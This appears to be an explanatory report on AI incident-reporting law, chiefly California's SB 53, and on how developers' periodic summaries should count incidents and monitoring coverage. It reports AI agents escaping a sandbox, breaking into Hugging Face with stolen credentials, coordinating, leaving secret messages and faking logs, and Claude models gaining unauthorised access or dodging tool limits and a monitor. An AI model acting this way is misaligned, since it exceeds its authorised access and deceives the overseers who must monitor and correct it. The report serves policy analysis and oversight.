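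Authorities may also have to release data they left out of their statistics if someone makes a freedom of information request. OAIC's *FOIREQ26/00195 Documents released*, a response to one such request, breaks down notifications by month and by the number of Australians affected, with some details removed. Before releasing such a table, an authority has to check it against everything it has already published.

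The case for naming organisations is strongest when the incident is no longer secret. Australian organisations must normally tell the people affected by a serious breach, so a public list of names, dates and numbers of people affected would reveal fairly little that was still confidential. The regulator could keep the technical account private until the organisation had fixed the weakness. A power company that stops an attack before customers notice has much more to lose from a public record, and the authority is also least likely to learn about that kind of attack any other way.

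## Periodic reports that AI laws require

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires both individual incident reports and periodic reports. As under Europe's cybersecurity rules, companies report in confidence and an authority publishes anonymous totals. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state.

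### What developers send to California

The duties depend on the size of the model and of the company. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains or starts training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

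| Document | Who produces it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Urgent disclosure | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The police or another suitable authority |
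| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Annual incident report | The Office of Emergency Services | From January 1, 2027 | The Legislature and the governor |

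A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less therefore sends the state only single reports.

The summaries concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

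Suppose a large developer has an unreleased model that writes much of its code. Its staff test whether the model could insert a hidden weakness, and conclude that it could but that reviewers would probably notice. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no incident to report. But if the test was part of an assessment of catastrophic risk, the company has to include the assessment in its next summary. The state can therefore use the summaries to learn about dangers well before they cause harm, which it mostly cannot do with incident reports.

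### What the law leaves out

SB 53 does not prescribe a format for the summaries. The company has to send "a summary of any assessment", which could be 40 pages with test results or a paragraph stating that the risk is low. Medicines regulators get reports with 20 numbered sections in a fixed order, so they can compare one report with the next. California may not be able to compare even two summaries from the same company.

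The law also does not expressly require an assessment each quarter. A company that assesses its internal use once a year might have nothing to summarise in the other three quarters, and it does not have to file a report confirming this. A missing summary is therefore not necessarily a violation. However, large developers must publish and comply with a framework that describes how they assess and manage risk from internal use. A company that promises quarterly assessments in its framework has to do them, but it could promise fewer.

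SB 53 lets the company set its own schedule, as long as the schedule is reasonable and the company tells the office in writing. The office does not have to approve the schedule, whereas European device makers need their authority's agreement before they can file periodic summaries. SB 53 also doesn't set a cut-off date for the data or a time limit for writing the summary, so a summary sent in October might cover events up to September or only up to June.

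The office must review every incident report from a developer, but the law does not require it to review the summaries. Only staff with a specific need to know may have access to the summaries. The office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage outright lies, but a vague summary would be much harder to challenge.

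AGORA, a database of AI legislation, has a copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law exempts both incident reports and summaries from California's public records law. The annual report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents that the office has reviewed since the last report, but it does not have to cover the summaries.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explains that late amendments removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure rules and replaced them with confidential summaries. Amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret, since a detailed account of how a model might escape its developer's controls could help someone steal or misuse the model. But the office could publish the number of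 summaries it received and the dates they covered without revealing such details. At a hearing in August 2026, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

In mid-2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, a closed test environment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a possible source of the test's answers, and broke in using stolen credentials,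 among other methods. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board on which they could communicate and that 700 joined the attack. Yet Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 has four kinds of critical safety incident, and the first three depend on harm:

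| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An unsupervised cyberattack, but nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
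| A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The fourth category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and this exclusion doesn't apply to the other categories. KQED describes it too broadly, as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability and had not told the models to leave the sandbox. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deception to subvert monitoring.

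The remaining question is whether this demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that SB 53 does not define. The agents' goal was to get the answers to a test, and stealing those is far less serious than causing a billion dollars in damage. But hundreds of agents that can coordinate an attack and hide it from their developer could presumably do much worse with a different goal. Snow gave the state's view on August 10, before METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their findings late that month. With that evidence, the office could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion.

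The first three categories do not allow this. According to the Assembly committee, late amendments deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Limiting reports to harmful incidents works fairly well for car crashes, because minor crashes are common and rarely foreshadow a disaster. It works badly when the main worry is a rare catastrophe, because the most useful warnings come from failures that happened to do little damage.

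Other cases fell outside the law too. Mission Local lists incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) shows that the public record also included Google by the end of September. The companies disclosed many of these incidents themselves and the press uncovered others, so nobody can tell how many remain unknown.

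Voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI decide what outsiders could examine. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The researchers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

If OpenAI had assessed the risk from the irregular behaviour in May and sent the state a quarterly summary at the end of June, the state would have had a warning at about the time of the attack. But SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to assess that risk, and the summaries are secret, so the public cannot find out whether it did.

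California eventually used other powers to get information. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, Duball reported on October 2 in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November the state sued the company, accusing it of making agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to Bonk (2026) in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. An investigation can go much deeper than a report, but it starts only once the authorities know something has happened.

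### An annual report with very little to count

The first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, according to *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of official reports. The register showed no early filing in August 2026.

If the Office of Emergency Services applies the threshold as Snow described it, the report could contain few incidents or none. That total would be correct under the law's definition, but readers could easily conclude that little went wrong in 2026. The governor's office refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The Office of Emergency Services could prevent the misunderstanding by printing the definition beside the total and giving the number of reports that did not qualify. Members of the public can also report incidents, though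 the agency doesn't have to review those reports.

Two other yearly documents are due at the start of 2027. The attorney general must publish anonymized information about reports from developers' employees, who may know about problems that their company decided not to report. The California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer.

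### Frontier models that the law doesn't count

Lawmakers may need to change the definition of a frontier model sooner than they expected. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year. These included some that advanced the frontier.

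SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan's "most" implies that Anthropic has. But the reporting duties apply model by model. A model below the threshold needs no transparency report and doesn't have to appear in the quarterly summary, and the company is only "encouraged" to report incidents that involve it.

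Suppose a developer has two models. It trained the older one with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a few teams still use it. The newer one is more capable and writes most of the company's code, but the developer trained it more efficiently, with 6 × 10^25 operations. The summary only has to cover the older model, so the developer could truthfully report that the risk from internal use is falling while the actual risk rises.

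Small differences in counting can also decide whether the law applies. SB 53 counts the computing used in the later stages of training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 3 × 10^25 in later stages totals 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered, but a company that counted only the first run would leave it out. The law does not mention the computing a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one, though that amount could be substantial.

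Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Anthropic's models have typically been too high, so people who relied on them probably assumed SB 53 covered models that it doesn't.

In its yearly review, the Department of Technology has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether others can verify this. Both considerations favour a computing threshold over a test of capabilities, because a company can plan its computing before training but can test a model only afterwards. Lowering the threshold would be the simplest fix. Small companies would still be exempt from the summaries because of the revenue test, though they would have to report incidents. But training keeps getting more efficient, so the state would have to keep lowering the threshold. For the summaries, it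 would be better to cover every model that a large developer uses internally and that performs at least as well as its models above the threshold. The developer already has the test results needed to apply this rule.

### Proposals for wider reporting

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

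That definition fits the Hugging Face attack almost exactly, but it would miss some related incidents. Shortly before OpenAI linked its models to the attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Posting there doesn't necessarily compromise anyone's confidential information, but the escape is just as informative about the sandbox. Extending the law to earlier stages of development would achieve little by itself, because SB 53's incident rule already applies to unreleased frontier models, and the incident report form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The Hugging Face attack fell outside the first three categories because they require serious harm.

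In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published advice on implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what they disclose. According to the report, decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks must be and how to sort incident information will shape the system for years. It recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and build up the state's capacity to evaluate AI systems.

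The quarterly summaries currently rely heavily on trust and get little verification. The state has no duty to review them, and outsiders cannot. One of the Carnegie report's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. They know the system from several sides, which is useful but also a reason to read the report with some care.

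California's own proposals go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations appeared on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and release, and a power to order a model's emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors.

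Independent testing would also help with the summaries if testers could compare a company's summary with its internal records. The wider incident reporting would reveal more if the new definition dropped the requirement for injury or enormous damage. These are recommendations, so SB 53's current definition remains in force until the Legislature changes it.

Industry's main objection to stricter rules is their cost. Critics raised it in August in response to OpenAI's request, before the state made its recommendations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive, said that smaller competitors might find such costs harder to absorb, so stricter rules could protect OpenAI's lead.

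Expense is a serious objection to compulsory security measures and constant monitoring, but a much weaker one to incident reports. An SB 53 report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Most of the expense comes from finding and investigating the incident, which a responsible developer would do anyway.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If developers had to report each failed attempt by a model to leave a sandbox, the office might receive thousands of reports and learn little from most of them. The office could instead require prompt reports when a model gains access to an outside system, regardless of the damage, and ask for a quarterly count of attempts that the developer blocked.

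### Periodic duties in other laws

Some AI laws require only single reports and others only periodic ones:

| Rules | Single reports | Periodic reports from companies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large frontier developers | Within 15 days or 24 hours | Summary of internal-use risk, normally every three months |
| SB 53, other frontier developers | Within 15 days or 24 hours | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | None |
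| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Updated model report at least every six months, with exceptions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | Probably similar to SB 53 |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | None | Yearly, from July 1, 2027 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The invented model, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, exceeds the EU threshold but not California's. The Act itself requires reports only of individual serious incidents. The duty to report periodically comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025.

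Companies that sign the code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report when something seriously undermines that reasoning, and at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. The report is more like a medicine's periodic report than California's summary is, because the company has to defend a conclusion.

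However, exceptions weaken the six-month rule. For example, a company can skip the update if the model and its use have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. A company that replaces its best model every few months may rarely have to write a scheduled update, although it must write a new report for each new model.

The code also defines reportable incidents more broadly. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one is injured. The Hugging Face attack looks like such a breach. But at least one of the models was unreleased, and the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable whether the EU rule covered the attack.

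New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought most of its text into line with SB 53, so large developers will probably owe New York similar summaries. However, the act gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, a shorter deadline than California's, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish yearly reports. Ziosi and colleagues say in their Carnegie report that SB 53 inspired the framework in Illinois too. Illinois may still have set different deadlines from California's, as New York did.

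SB 243, which California passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data on its website, so the public will see more of these reports than of the summaries under SB 53.

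The law does not require operators to report individual deaths or harmful conversations. It also does not require them to report how many people use the chatbot, so readers cannot calculate a rate of referrals. A referral does not show that the chatbot responded well, because the chatbot may have encouraged self-harm for an hour before giving the person a helpline number.

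## What an AI developer's periodic summary should count

SB 53 lets developers decide what to put in the quarterly summaries they send to California. The reports they already publish voluntarily are a good place to start, because they show which figures a developer can produce and which are missing.

### Risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In the August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), the company rates the risks from misaligned models (ones that act against their developer's intentions), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, and it defends each rating.

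Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company did so because recent incidents had made it less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Someone who saw only the two ratings could easily conclude that the models had started to behave worse.

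The August edition also revealed an older failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of suspicious conversations. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

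Anthropic later used a Claude model to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety tests. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Dividing 1,197 by 133 million would not give a proper rate, because one transcript can contain many exchanges, but the figures show how much unprotected use there was and how Anthropic checked it. The company also changed its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". Other developers should also openly correct their earlier editions.

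Outside reviewers have been more critical. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February edition did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR reviewed the August edition in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much the company had disclosed but thought it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main categories of risk.

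The reviewers did not all have the same access. For the automated-research section of the August edition, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the company's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. A developer that cites an outside review should state what the reviewers saw and who could change the text.

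A periodic summary should count incidents such as a model in internal use acting outside its authorised container. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in September that Anthropic had not answered a question about how many times this had happened in the past year.

### Eleven million banned accounts

Anthropic also publishes half-yearly totals of the accounts it bans. The latest, from Anthropic (2026), is almost eight times the one that Anthropic published in January. The table also includes the oldest figures, from Anthropic (2025):

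| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic received about three or four appeals per 100 bans in each period, but a much larger share of them succeeded in 2026. It may have banned more people by mistake, or it may have become more willing to reverse a ban. Anthropic does not give the total number of accounts or the reasons for the bans. Someone who tried to write malware counts the same as someone who logged in from a country where Anthropic does not offer its service, so the number of bans is a very poor measure of dangerous use.

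Anthropic's child-safety figures are hard to compare over time because both the unit counted and the detection methods changed. Anthropic says it sent 613 pieces of content to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first half of 2026 it counted 15,079 reports, each of which can cover several pieces of content. In early 2025 Anthropic described only software that recognises known images, but it later added classifiers that can detect new ones.

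The latest edition does separate the two methods, with 12,614 reports from matching known images and 2,018 from the classifier. Another 193 concerned other kinds of exploitation. The three figures add up to 14,825, 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference.

OpenAI publishes both the number of reports it sends and the number of pieces of content they cover, and the two counts can show very different trends. It sent 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. The number of reports rose 79-fold, while the number of pieces of content rose 23-fold.

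Developers also describe how criminals and governments misuse their models. In September, Anthropic (2026) published case studies covering December 2025 to August 2026, and OpenAI and Google publish similar accounts. These accounts are useful for learning how attackers work, but the companies choose which cases to publish, so a reader cannot tell how common such attacks are.

### Three incidents, then four

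After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic looked for similar cases in about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests in which the model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

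In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The incident rate depends heavily on which uses are counted as exposure. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 21 per million, but four in 481 million is about 0.008 per million. The first rate covers cybersecurity tests with possible internet access, while the second also includes a huge number of tasks in which the model had little opportunity to attack anyone. A developer should therefore divide incidents by the uses in which they could have happened, and report total use separately.

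The number of incidents also depends on how the company groups them. One of Anthropic's four incidents consisted of four test runs in which the same model attacked the same target, so the company could have reported seven incidents instead.

Sessions are a reasonable unit of exposure for a chatbot, but less so for agents. Each of Anthropic's seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so counting one as equal to a two-minute question would be misleading. Agent hours, or the number of actions taken with access to outside systems, would be better. For harm that builds up in one person over many conversations, such as emotional dependence, the number of users matters more.

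A risk can look smaller when it is measured per completion than when it is measured per session. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a monitoring result in which the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single output, and an agent may produce hundreds in one session. If every completion had an independent 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction, about 5% of sessions with 500 completions would contain at least one case.

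### When monitoring grows faster than use

An invented developer offers an agent that writes software. It counts an incident whenever the agent tries to bypass a restriction, and it found all of its incidents in sessions covered by an automatic monitor:

| | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 40 million |
| Share of sessions monitored | 20% | 80% |
| Monitored sessions | 2 million | 32 million |
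| Incidents found | 6 | 12 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Incidents per million monitored sessions | 3 | 0.375 |

The number of incidents doubled, but the rate per session halved and the rate per monitored session fell by almost 90%. The rate per monitored session is the fairest comparison, because the monitor could find incidents only in the sessions it covered. At the first half's rate per monitored session, the company would have found about 96 incidents in the second half of the year instead of 12. If that rate had not changed, the probability of at least six of the 18 incidents falling in the first half would have been about 1 in 2,400.

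But the fall doesn't prove that the agent became safer. The company may have started by monitoring the riskiest sessions, such as those in which the agent could reach customers' servers. Suppose there were 2 million of these in the first half and 4 million in the second, all monitored, with three incidents per million in both periods. They would account for all six incidents in the first half and all 12 in the second. The other 28 million sessions monitored in the second half would have had none, and the overall rate would have fallen only because the company had started to monitor safer sessions. Separate rates for risky and ordinary sessions would show this.

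The monitor may also have started catching a smaller share of incidents. A company that has to watch 16 times as many sessions might switch to a cheaper monitor. If the old one caught 80% of incidents and the new one catches 10%, the true rate was 3.75 per million monitored sessions in both halves. The company can test this by staging incidents and counting how many the monitor catches.

Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught three of its break-ins. One type, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as only a simulation. The company's new blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. A summary should therefore give both the share of sessions each monitor covers and the share of staged incidents it catches.

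In the invented example, 8 million sessions went unmonitored in each half of the year. If incidents were as common in these sessions as in the monitored ones, they contained about 24 incidents in the first half and three in the second. The true total would then have fallen from 30 to 15 while the published count doubled. But people who want to misuse the agent may seek out unmonitored ways to reach it, which would give the unmonitored sessions a higher incident rate. A small random check would not show whether this was happening, because even at three incidents per million, a sample of 100,000 sessions would probably contain none.

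Actual monitoring coverage also changes between editions. In August 2026, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its next risk report may contain more incidents for that reason alone. The company could avoid confusion by also giving the count for the types of use it monitored before August.

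### Near misses, severity and late discoveries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents are similar, a summary limited to harmful ones would leave out most of the evidence. Wei and Heim also warn that a very low reporting threshold can overwhelm the people who read the reports, but counting incidents automatically would largely avoid this.

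Anthropic did part of this in October, when it described four kinds of minor unintended action. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The company considered these much less severe than the break-ins, so a single total covering both would be fairly meaningless.

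The invented developer can avoid that problem by sorting incidents by outcome. Suppose that it installs a better monitor in December and uses it to search the whole year's monitored sessions again. It finds two more incidents in the first half and none in the second:

| What the agent did | January to June, first published | January to June, revised | July to December | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
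| Tried to bypass a restriction and failed | 4 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Succeeded, but harmed nobody | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Succeeded and caused harm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The revised rate for the first half is four per million monitored sessions, so the improvement was larger than it first seemed. But the year's only harmful incident happened in the second half, and the company should describe it individually even if the overall rate looks good.

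The revised column matters because developers can discover incidents long after they happen. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026, but the company did not disclose it until September. If each edition covered only newly discovered incidents, readers might think the break-in happened in the summer. A cumulative table sorted by date of occurrence, with the date of discovery beside each serious case, would prevent this.

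A summary should also give results for each model. In a simulation of one of its break-ins, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. If users moved from the old model to the new ones, the combined rate would fall even though no model had changed. That would be an improvement for users, but the old model would be no safer for those still using it.

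### What researchers propose

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They suggest that a reporting system may need to choose between learning from incidents and holding companies responsible for them, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to report less. Governments could run a separate system for each purpose. A developer's summary is mainly useful for learning, and a regulator that punished high counts might encourage companies to monitor less. Penalties for false figures and unexplained cuts in monitoring would make more sense.

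They also recommend precise definitions. When some US states did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, companies failed to report cases in which the thief also took the encryption key. An AI developer could similarly exploit a vague definition, for example by excluding every incident in a "test", even one in which the model attacked a real company.

Users, outside researchers and employees may know about incidents that a monitor misses, so Wei and Heim want reporting channels for all three groups. A summary could show how many incidents came from each source. If users reported ten incidents in monitored sessions and the monitor had caught only two of them, the company would have good evidence that its automatic count was too low.

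Their paper is a guide to design choices and does not test whether any of them would make AI safer. It also leaves open how best to define an AI incident, just as Sidhu and colleagues left open how to count recurring failures.

### Why news reports cannot supply the rates

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect cases from news stories and volunteers. They cannot supply incident rates because they lack data on how much people use each system and what share of incidents becomes public. For example, Anthropic's first three break-ins became public only because the company searched its own records and disclosed what it found.

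The databases can also penalise openness. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents and hazards in the press. Its entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is based on news of Anthropic's risk report, so publishing a periodic report added to the company's record. A competitor that had the same problems but published nothing would have had no such entry.

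Wei and Heim add that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that developers and governments are not involved enough in them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says there is still little systematic data on how common or severe the harm from criminal uses of AI-generated content is. Press-based databases are better for discovering new kinds of harm and for checking a developer's summary. If the summary omits a well-documented incident, the developer should have to explain why.

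### Trade secrets, comparisons and catastrophes

Developers may object that the number of sessions is a trade secret, since competitors could use it to estimate sales, and that details of the monitoring could help attackers avoid it. Publishing an index instead would address much of this concern. If the invented developer set its monitored sessions for the first half at 100, the figure for the second half would be 1,600. Readers could still calculate how the rate had changed and whether chance was a plausible explanation, since both calculations need only the ratio between the two session counts. A regulator or auditor could see the exact numbers. Anthropic has published some large exposure figures, such as the 133 million exchanges, so secrecy is not always essential.

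Comparing companies with each other is harder, because one developer's agents may write code while another's answer customers' questions, and each company defines and detects incidents differently. It is therefore easiest to compare a company with its own past. To compare several companies, an outside body can apply one method to all of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessing the risk from agents that the four companies used internally over the same month. This is a little like the EU's joint assessment of all medicines with the same active substance, except that the AI companies took part voluntarily.

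Voluntary schemes often fail to attract enough participants. Wei and Heim describe a confidential near-miss reporting system for American railways, which only 23 of about 800 companies had joined. An AI company that publishes its failures may also look worse than competitors that don't. Common rules would remove that disadvantage, though the companies would first have to agree on what to count.

The most serious objection is that catastrophes are too rare to count. By the rule of three, 40 million sessions without a catastrophe are still compatible with an average of up to three per 40 million sessions. No developer could accept that risk, so a count of zero is almost no reassurance. Counting near misses helps only if they resemble the early stages of a catastrophe. Past counts may also be a poor guide to the risks of a new model with abilities that no earlier model had.

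For these risks, a developer needs to explain what its models can do, what would stop them from causing a disaster, and how it has tested those safeguards. Anthropic attempts this in its risk reports, and counts can show where such a case for safety is wrong. For example, if the case depends on noticing any model that reaches the internet, one unnoticed break-in puts the whole case in doubt.
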